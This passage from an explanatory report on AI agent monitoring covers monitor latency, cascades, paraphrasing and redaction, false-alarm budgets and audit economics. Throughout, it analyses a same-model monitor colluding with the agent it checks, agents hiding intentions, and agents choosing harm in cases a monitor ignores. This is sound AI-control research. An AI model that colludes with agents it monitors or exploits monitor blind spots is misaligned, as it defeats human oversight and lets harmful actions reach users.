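A paraphrase has to be about as long as the original, and the monitor cannot give a sound verdict until the last sentence has arrived. A paraphraser as fast as Chen and colleagues' monitor would take about 9.5 seconds to write 500 tokens. The monitor in *StepGuard* (2026) writes about 196 tokens in 0.6 seconds, and a paraphraser of that speed would need about 1.5 seconds for the same 500 tokens. Redaction adds almost no delay if simple software does it. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) measured about 0.24 milliseconds per call for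 a tool that finds and blanks sensitive text by matching patterns, in a test that used a dummy instead of a language model.

Developers can shorten the wait for a paraphrase by rewriting each step as it happens, so that only the newest text is left to rewrite when the agent proposes an action. They can also leave code and commands unchanged. A 60-token explanation would take little more than a second to rewrite even at the slower speed.

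Monitors can also spend less time reading by reusing earlier processing. Both stages of Claude Code's monitor read the same text, so the second can reuse nearly all of the first's processing and spend most of its time writing its reasoning. Exempting low-risk actions, such as reading files, saves the most time because those actions don't have to wait for the monitor.

### How do the delays add up?

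Checks that run one after another add their times together. Monitors that read the same action simultaneously take only as long as the slowest:

$$T_{\text{sequence}} = t_1 + t_2 + \dots + t_k \qquad T_{\text{parallel}} = \max(t_1, t_2, \dots, t_k)$$

If three monitors take 0.5, 1 and 3 seconds to check an action, running them one after another delays the action by 4.5 seconds, while running them at the same time delays it by 3 seconds. Both arrangements use the same amount of computation.

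A large panel tends to be slower than its typical member. If each of five monitors is unusually slow on one check in ten, and they are slow independently, at least one of them will be slow on 41% of checks. The delay also depends on the voting rule. If any monitor can block an action, a block can take effect at the first objection, but an approval needs all five answers. Under majority voting, the decision can be made as soon as three verdicts match.

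*ChannelGuard* (2026) shows how much delay repeated checks can add. Its small classifier takes about 5 milliseconds, but a language model also judges each piece of work five times, taking about 2.4 seconds each time. Cutting the five judgements to three would save roughly 40% of the running time, as expected if they run in sequence and take up most of that time. Running all five at once would probably save more.

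The following example puts these rules together. An agent takes 200 actions, and 140 of them are exempt. A fast monitor checks the other 60 at 0.5 seconds each and escalates 8.5% of them, about five, to a slow monitor that takes 8 seconds. The added delay is

$$60 \times 0.5 + 60 \times 0.085 \times 8 = 30 + 40.8 \approx 71 \text{ seconds}$$

The 8.5% is the share of harmless calls that the first stage of Claude Code's monitor flagged. The two times are assumptions, because Anthropic says only that the monitor may slightly affect the speed of tool calls. At 5.2 seconds a step, the agent's own work takes about 17 minutes, so the checks make the task 7% longer.

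If a paraphraser writes 100 tokens a second and has to rewrite 500 tokens before each check, it adds a delay of 5 seconds. The slow monitor can read the same paraphrase as the fast one.

| Design | Added delay | Increase in task time |
|---|---|---|
| 60 actions checked, 8.5% escalated | 71 seconds | 7% |
| Rewrite only before the slow check | 96 seconds | 9% |
| No exemptions, all 200 actions checked | 236 seconds | 23% |
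| Rewrite before all 60 checks | 371 seconds | 36% |
| Slow monitor checks all 60, no rewrite | 480 seconds | 46% |

Rewriting before every check makes the delay more than five times as long. Rewriting only the escalated cases is much quicker, but the fast monitor then reads the agent's original wording. This would be reasonable if the developer worried about collusion only in the slow monitor, for example because the fast one was a probe.

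Individual delays vary widely around the averages. In the basic design, about 55 of the checked actions wait half a second, which few users would notice, and the other five wait 8.5 seconds.

### What have researchers measured?

Blocking checks can be quick if they rarely call a large model. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) first runs simple checks on where an action and its data came from, and calls a language model only for uncertain cases. *StepGuard*'s monitor inspects every tool call on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed several monitors for robots on harmless tasks in a simulator, excluding the time taken by the robot's own planner.

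| Check | Conditions | Added delay |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent-Sentry*, language model judges every action | Two actions per run, two graphics processors | 2.4 seconds per run |
| *Agent-Sentry*, language model judges 3.1% of actions | Same | 0.073 seconds per run |
| *StepGuard* | 4.22 checks per task | 2.53 seconds per task |
| Robot monitor, fixed rules | Harmless simulated tasks | About 0 seconds per task |
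| Robot monitor, one call to a small trained model per check | Same | 0.12 to 0.60 seconds per task |
| Robot monitor, debate between several agents | Same | 9.72 seconds per task |
| Robot monitor, reasoning about every action | Same | 22.81 seconds per task |

The hardware and tasks differ too much to rank the systems, but within the robot study, more calls and more reasoning meant more delay. *ToolSafe* (2026) similarly found that one check by AGrail, a monitor that is itself an agent, took about eight times as long as a check by a single model.

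A delay given as a percentage needs more careful interpretation than one given in seconds, because it also depends on how fast the working agent is. *StepGuard* reports that its checks take 7.24% of the total task time, which implies tasks of about 35 seconds. If the working agent became twice as fast and the monitor did not, the same checks would take 13.5%.

*Beyond Content Safety* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant measurement for parallel checks. The paper's monitor reads each step of a model's reasoning as soon as a blank line marks its end, and stops the model if the step looks wrong. In one test, an attacker had planted misleading worked examples in the prompts given to DeepSeek-V3.2. Runs with the monitor took about 4% longer than runs without it.

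That 4% may be too low for ordinary use. Wang and colleagues timed only runs under attack, and in this test the monitor reduced the attack's success rate from 78% to zero, often by stopping the reasoning early. This saves time that a harmless run would not save. Under a different attack, early stops made the monitored runs about a third faster than the unmonitored ones.

The design splits text into steps at blank lines, so it works badly when a model writes none. When one model fell into a loop without blank lines, the monitor received the whole loop as a single enormous step, and the total time rose from 41.9 to 50.1 seconds, an increase of 19%. Wang and colleagues suggest dividing the text by length instead.

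### Waiting for a person

Human approval is a blocking check with no natural time limit. OpenAI's software can store a paused run and resume it when the answer comes, which might be the next morning. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI advises developers to refuse the action if a review times out. Allowing the action instead would avoid the delay, but a monitor could then let harmful work through by responding too slowly.

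Good figures on how long human reviews take are scarce, and Anthropic's experiment with paid testers gives no times. If a review takes five minutes, it adds 300 seconds to the example above, as much as all 60 rewrites combined.

Claude Code avoids most of these waits by telling the agent why the monitor blocked an action and letting it look for another approach. Only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session does it ask the user, or end the session if no user is present. A false alarm therefore usually adds one more step.

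OpenAI's monitor for its Astra models can pause a whole task. According to *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026), ChatGPT and Codex users may then have to review the action, while a task running through OpenAI's API stops. OpenAI warns that the monitor will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

When a person has to clear false alarms, the false-positive rate can matter more than the monitor's speed. If 5% of the 60 checks in the example raised false alarms and each took five minutes to clear, the agent would wait 15 minutes, nearly doubling the length of the task. A slower monitor with a 1% rate would cut that wait by 12 minutes, so it would reduce the total delay even if each check took 10 seconds longer.

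## How can the measures be combined within a budget?

Because false alarms can cost more time than a slow monitor does, a developer can't sensibly choose a monitor, its threshold and a paraphraser one at a time. The choice is between whole designs. For a design *d*, let *R* be its recall, *F* the number of false alarms, *C* the computing cost and *D* the delay. The developer's problem is then

$$\max_d R(d) \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(d) \le F_{\max},\quad C(d) \le C_{\max},\quad D(d) \le D_{\max}$$

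The limits depend on how many alerts the reviewers can handle, how much the company will spend on computing, and how long users will wait.

Suppose an agent takes 100,000 actions, of which 100 are harmful. A screen that uses little compute flags 95 of the harmful actions and 8% of the harmless ones, which is 7,992. These 8,087 actions, or 8.1% of the total, go to a large monitor, which blocks 90% of the harmful actions it receives and 5% of the harmless ones. Together, the two stages block 85.5% of all the harmful actions and raise about 400 false alarms, which would take a person about 33 hours to clear at five minutes each. These rates are invented, but they are close to those of Claude Code's two-stage monitor.

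### How should a developer spend a false-alarm budget?

Suppose there are 100 harmful actions and about 100,000 harmless ones, and the reviewers can handle no more than 400 false alarms. Deletions on a shared server make up 30% of the harmful actions and 0.1% of the harmless ones. Transfers of files to an outside address make up 20% of the harmful actions and 2% of the harmless ones. Flagging every deletion would catch 30 harmful actions and cause about 100 false alarms, while flagging every transfer would catch 20 and cause about 2,000. If nothing else distinguishes the cases, the developer should flag all the deletions and a random 15% of the transfers, which would catch 33 harmful actions within the limit. Flagging only transfers would catch four within the same limit.

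The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved that this way of spending the budget is optimal. Let $g_1(x)$ and $g_0(x)$ be the probabilities of seeing evidence *x* when an action is harmful and when it is harmless, and let *T*(*x*) be the probability of flagging it. *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems* (2024) gives their problem as

$$\max_{T}\ \mathbb{E}_{x \sim g_1}[T(x)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{x \sim g_0}[T(x)] \le \alpha$$

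The first expectation is the recall, the second is the false-positive rate, and α is the most the developer will accept. The solution is to flag an action when

$$\frac{g_1(x)}{g_0(x)} > \lambda$$

This fraction, the likelihood ratio, is 300 for the deletions and 10 for the transfers. The developer lowers λ until the budget runs out, flagging at random among cases exactly on the boundary. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, shows that varying λ gives the highest possible recall at each false-positive rate.

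Nobody knows the two distributions for a real agent, so developers set a threshold on a monitor's score instead. This works as well as a threshold on the likelihood ratio only if a higher score always means a higher ratio. The rule also assumes that the harmful cases are fixed, but an agent that knows which cases the monitor ignores could choose to cause harm in those.

With several budgets, each resource gets a price. A generalised version of the rule, which *Neyman-Pearson and equal opportunity* (2023) reproduces from a statistics textbook, covers any number of limits. Applied to the choice of which actions to send to the large monitor, it means sending an action when

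$$h(x) > k_F f(x) + k_C c(x)$$

Here *h* is the expected number of harmful actions caught by checking *x*, *f* is the expected number of false alarms, and *c* is the computing cost. The weights $k_F$ and $k_C$ rise as the budgets for false alarms and computing get tighter. A single threshold for all traffic is therefore wasteful when some actions cost more to check than others. If one action's transcript is fifty times as long as another's, that action should have to look more suspicious before the developer pays for a second reading.

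### Which designs survive a comparison?

To compare designs, we assume that the screen is a linear probe, which uses almost no computing and can't collude in the way a language model might. The large monitor is a same-model monitor. One unit of computing is the amount it uses to read one action, and a check takes 8 seconds.

Paraphrasing an action and then checking it costs 7 units and takes 13 seconds. Doing this only for the 8.1% of actions that the screen escalates costs 0.57 units per action, averaged over all actions.

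We also assume that paraphrasing lowers the honest monitor's recall on the actions it reads from 90% to 88%, and that redaction lowers it to 80%. We assume a colluding monitor catches no harmful actions unless the developer paraphrases or redacts the text, in which case it catches 40%. An outside monitor, from another developer, has a recall of 80% and the same 5% false-positive rate and price. Its errors have a correlation of 0.39 with the large monitor's, the average Kohli found among nine judges. For a second copy of the large monitor, the correlation is 0.91, the same as between two answers from one model in the study of numerical estimates.

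Each cascade in the table differs from the basic one in one way. When two monitors read an action, they read it at the same time, and either can block it. "Colluding" means that the same-model monitor colludes, if the design has one.

| Design | Recall, honest | Recall, colluding | False alarms | Units per action | Average delay (seconds) | Dominated by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic cascade | 85.5% | 0% | 400 | 0.08 | 0.6 | None |
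| Looser screen (flags 98% of harmful, 20% of harmless) | 88.2% | 0% | 999 | 0.20 | 1.6 | Outside monitor added |
| Escalated actions redacted | 76.0% | 38% | 400 | 0.08 | 0.6 | Outside monitor as replacement |
| Escalated actions paraphrased | 83.6% | 38% | 400 | 0.57 | 1.1 | None |
| Second copy added | 86.3% | 0% | 434 | 0.16 | 0.6 | None |
| Outside monitor added | 88.7% | 76% | 631 | 0.16 | 0.6 | None |
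| Outside monitor as replacement | 76.0% | 76% | 400 | 0.08 | 0.6 | None |
| No screen, large monitor reads everything | 90.0% | 0% | 4,995 | 1.00 | 8.0 | None |
| No screen, everything paraphrased | 88.0% | 40% | 4,995 | 7.00 | 13.0 | Outside monitor added |

Paraphrasing everything is the most clearly wasteful option, because adding an outside monitor to the cascade catches more harm with less than a fortieth of the computation, whether or not the same-model monitor colludes.

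Redaction is also dominated, but more narrowly and only because of the assumed 10-point loss. If the loss were 9 points, redaction's honest recall would be slightly above the replacement monitor's and it would no longer be dominated. If there were no loss, as seems possible for Claude Code, redaction would dominate the basic cascade. The evidence on redaction ranges from an improvement to a loss of 18 points or more, so a developer has to measure its effect before deciding whether to use it.

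Some designs stay on the frontier although few developers would want them. Dropping the screen yields 4.5 more catches than the basic cascade but about 4,600 more false alarms, or 85 hours of review per extra catch. The looser screen requires about 18 hours per extra catch, and adding the outside monitor requires about 6. The 85-hour figure is probably too high, because most of the actions a screen passes are easy to recognise as harmless and the large monitor would wrongly block fewer than 5% of them.

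Suppose the developer can accept 500 false alarms, 0.2 units per action and an average delay of one second. Four designs fit these limits: the basic cascade, the redacted one, the one with a second copy, and the one with the outside monitor as replacement. The second copy gives the highest expected recall if the same-model monitor is very unlikely to collude, and the replacement does if the chance of collusion is above about 12%. If the limit is raised to 650 false alarms, the developer can keep the large monitor and add the outside one, which gives higher recall than all four designs however likely collusion is. Reviewing the false alarms then takes about 19 hours longer than with the basic cascade, so reviewers' time is the limit worth relaxing first.

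*Constitutional Classifiers++* allows the same comparison with real systems. The cascade of two classifiers dominates both of the older designs because it used less compute, refused less ordinary traffic, and had fewer serious gaps per attempt. The final system used even less compute and had a lower rate of gaps, but it refused slightly more ordinary traffic, so it doesn't dominate the cascade. Cunningham and colleagues still reasonably call it the best trade-off. It is uncertain whether the final system is safer than the cascade, since testers found very few gaps in either.

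### How do the measures affect each other?

The second stage never sees the cases that the first stage misses, so recall in the example would be 95% even if the large monitor were perfect. Sending more cases to the second stage raises that limit but doesn't always improve results much. Majhi and colleagues widened the band of uncertain scores that their filter escalates, and on four of five test sets the combined measure of misses and false alarms changed by no more than a few thousandths. On the fifth, which covers toxic language, the wider band sent most of the traffic to the slowest stage and raised the average time from 59 to 75 milliseconds.

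The first stage can also account for most of the cost, because it reads everything. In the cascade of two classifiers, the first cost only a third as much per exchange as the second but made up about 77% of the total. If the screen in the worked example cost a third of a unit instead of almost nothing, the basic cascade would cost 0.41 units per action, of which the screen would account for 0.33. Making the screen cheaper would then save far more than escalating fewer cases.

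When two monitors make the same mistakes, a cascade can raise many more false alarms than expected. The large monitor's 5% false-positive rate is its rate on the harmless actions that the screen has flagged. Suppose a developer had instead measured 5% on ordinary traffic and multiplied it by the screen's 8%, expecting 400 false alarms. If the two monitors' mistakes on harmless actions had a correlation of 0.39, the large monitor would wrongly block 34% of the harmless actions that reached it, and the cascade would raise about 2,700 false alarms. Recall would rise slightly, to about 88%, because the harmful actions that got past the screen would tend to be ones the large monitor would also have missed. Developers therefore need to test a second stage on the cases that the first stage escalates.

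Losses from paraphrasing and redaction can compound. If each keeps the share of catches assumed above, using both would cut the honest monitor's recall from 90% to about 78%, and the cascade's to 74%. The real loss could be larger. Suppose the agent's explanation and a tool's output both reveal that a branch belongs to someone else. If only the output is redacted, or only the explanation is paraphrased vaguely, the monitor can still get this information from the other source, but if both happen, it gets no warning.

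Sometimes one measure makes another pointless. A developer who deletes the agent's explanations and leaves the commands unchanged has nothing left to paraphrase, so the 0.49 units that paraphrasing adds in the example would bring no benefit. The order of redacting and paraphrasing also matters. Redacting first leaves less text to paraphrase, so paraphrasing uses less of the budget. If paraphrasing comes first, it may reword the labels that the redaction software uses to find what to delete.

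Two monitors can also read different things, so that neither loss affects the whole system. In its account of Claude Code, Anthropic argues that a monitor that reads only actions complements one that reads the chain of thought. The action-only monitor can catch a harmful command from an agent that hides its intentions, and the chain-of-thought monitor can catch a plan behind commands that look harmless. Using both requires two checks instead of one and adds a second source of false alarms.

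When any monitor can block an action, those false alarms add up. Five monitors with independent errors and a 5% false-positive rate each would wrongly block 23% of the harmless escalated actions, or about 1,800. To keep that number at 400, the developer would have to cut each monitor's rate to about 1%, which would make every monitor miss more harm. The second copy in the table adds few false alarms, but it finds less than one additional harmful action per 100,000 actions and doubles the computing cost.

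### Whose objection should count?

The Neyman-Pearson rule also applies to combinations of verdicts, which gives the operator more options than requiring both monitors to object or only one. *Low-complexity Distributed Detection with One-bit Memory Under Neyman-Pearson Criterion* (2021) describes the method for sensors that each report yes or no. The operator sorts the possible patterns of reports, of which *n* sensors produce at most $2^n$, by likelihood ratio. Starting with the highest ratio, the operator then selects patterns that will raise an alarm until the false-alarm budget is used up.

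The large monitor and the outside monitor can produce four patterns. The shares below are for escalated actions when both monitors are honest.

| Verdicts | Share of harmful actions | Share of harmless actions | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both object | 76.7% | 2.1% | 36 |
| Only the large same-model monitor objects | 13.3% | 2.9% | 4.6 |
| Only the outside monitor objects | 3.3% | 2.9% | 1.1 |
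| Neither objects | 6.7% | 92.1% | 0.07 |

Blocking only the cases that both monitors flag produces 168 false alarms. Also blocking the cases that only the large monitor flags brings the total to 400. A developer with a limit of 400 false alarms would stop there, and so would block exactly what the large monitor flags and ignore the outside monitor.

Giving little weight to an objection from the outside monitor alone is right when both monitors are honest, but it is a serious mistake when the large monitor is colluding. If the large monitor passes every harmful action, the outside monitor objects alone to 80% of them, and the likelihood ratio of a lone objection rises from 1.1 to about 28. The developer doesn't know whether the large monitor is colluding, so the ratio to use is an average of the two, weighted by the chance of collusion. Once that chance passes about 11%, an objection from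 the outside monitor alone deserves more weight than one from the large monitor alone. A developer who tunes the rules for combining monitors on past errors can therefore end up discarding the signal that would expose collusion.

### What does economic theory say about the price of preventing collusion?

Economists have studied a similar choice in auditing, between cheap insiders and expensive outsiders. According to *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996), Jean Tirole in 1986 was the first to analyse bribes in a contract between a principal, a supervisor and an agent. His model had only one supervisor, so the principal could not use a second one as a check.

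*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1993) models shareholders who can check a manager's claims with internal auditors, who cost nothing but may collude with the manager, or external auditors, who cost money but never collude. The best contract may use the internal auditors and also send external ones at random. In the model, harsher punishment for the manager raises the bribe the manager will pay to avoid it, so preventing collusion costs the shareholders more.

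A same-model monitor is like an internal auditor, except that it isn't free, and an outside monitor is like an external auditor. In the worked example, the developer could have the outside monitor read a random 20% of the escalated actions that the large monitor passes. This would add only about 0.015 units per action and about 46 false alarms. If the large monitor were colluding, the outside monitor would catch about 15 of the 100 harmful actions. This is poor protection against any single harmful action, but it would expose the collusion, because the outside monitor would average less than one such catch if the large monitor were honest. A person would still have to confirm which of the outside monitor's objections were correct.

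The results of the 1993 model depend heavily on the assumption that external auditors never collude. Kofman and Lawarrée dropped that assumption in *A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence*, where every supervisor can be bribed. One way to prevent bribery is to match the bribe. If an agent stands to lose 100 from a truthful report, it will pay up to 100 for a false one, so the principal has to offer the supervisor 100 for the truth. The principal then gains nothing from supervision, because the reward equals the amount that the truthful report recovers.

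Adding a second supervisor prevents the bargain. Suppose the agent can now spend only 50 on bribing each supervisor. When the two reports differ, the principal gives the truthful supervisor 60 and imposes a punishment worth 60 on the liar. If a supervisor expects the other to lie, telling the truth earns 60 and lying earns 50. If she expects the other to tell the truth, telling the truth earns nothing and lying loses 10, because the punishment exceeds the bribe. Telling the truth is better in both cases, so in equilibrium neither supervisor lies and the principal never pays the reward. The principal must still pay the second supervisor's wage, and Kofman and Lawarrée suspect that this cost explains why such arrangements are rare.

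Sending the second supervisor only some of the time would save money. But if the supervisors never know whether they are first or second, or always know, the principal can't stop collusion within reasonable limits on rewards and punishments. The scheme works if the principal sometimes tells the second supervisor that it is second and doesn't let the agent find out whether the supervisor knows. A supervisor who knows that a false report has already gone in can expose it and collect the reward at no risk, so it would want a larger bribe than an agent who has already paid once can profitably offer.

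This theory applies poorly to copies of one model. Kofman and Lawarrée require that the two supervisors can't communicate, and they note that collusion is more likely when the game repeats. Copies may coordinate without communicating, and they would play this game thousands of times a day. A developer also has no obvious way to pay a monitor 60, and a monitor that shares the working agent's aims doesn't need a bribe to collude. The theory still offers some support, though weaker, for adding a second monitor with different training, whose verdict the first can't predict.

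### Can it be cheaper to tolerate collusion?

Preventing collusion is not always worthwhile. In another 1996 article, Kofman and Lawarrée showed that a principal may do better to accept the risk of collusion when the supervisor is more likely to be honest than dishonest, because the principal pays for deterrence even when the supervisor is honest.

The worked example involves the same choice. Paraphrasing the escalated actions loses 1.9 catches if the large monitor is honest and gains 38 if it colludes. If the chance of collusion is 1%, the expected result is a loss of about 1.5 catches, on top of the extra computing and delay. If the chance is below the break-even point of just under 5%, the developer can expect to catch more harm without paraphrasing.

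*La collusion dans les firmes* (Vafaï, 2015) reaches the opposite conclusion, that a firm exposed to both kinds of collusion does best to deter both, using a model in which the principal can also collude with the supervisor. The conclusions differ because the models make different assumptions about who can collude with whom, so neither is a general rule for AI monitors. The break-even chance also falls if a colluding monitor would pass the most damaging actions.

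### What happened when auditors in Gujarat got new incentives?

The best field evidence on the cost of honest monitoring comes from a two-year experiment on pollution auditing with 473 plants in the Indian state of Gujarat, reported in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). Gujarat requires highly polluting plants to hire private auditors, who measure their emissions and report to the regulator.

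Under the existing rules, the plant chose and paid its own auditor. The average fee was about 24,000 rupees, while the measurements for a textile plant cost an estimated 40,000 rupees. Some auditors were evidently not taking all the readings they reported. Independent engineers measured the same emissions again and found that 29% of audits had falsely reported that a plant met the standard.

For a randomly chosen half of the plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed 45,000 rupees per audit from a central fund. Engineers also rechecked a random 20% of readings, without warning the plants or the auditors. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The least accurate quarter of auditors received 35,000 rupees, the next quarter 40,000, and the most accurate half 52,500, which kept the average at 45,000.

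False reports of compliance fell by 80%. Emissions fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest plants. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so the improvement didn't depend on finding more honest auditors.

The fee was nearly 90% higher than before, and the rechecks cost extra, but much of the extra money paid for real work. Duflo and colleagues estimate that doing the measurements properly added about 26,000 rupees to an auditor's costs, more than the 21,000-rupee rise in the average fee. The old audits had been cheap partly because the auditors weren't doing the work. A very cheap AI monitor may also be failing to check properly, and measuring its recall would show whether it is.

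The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which one mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on each other. If auditors were paid more but not rechecked, they could keep the extra money and still take side payments. Rechecks without random assignment would be weak, because a reputation for leniency would still win an auditor repeat business.

A developer can accidentally reward leniency, much as the plants did, by keeping whichever monitor draws the fewest complaints from users. This can happen even though AI monitors don't look for clients. Random rechecks by an outside monitor would offset that reward only if their results also decided which monitor the developer keeps.
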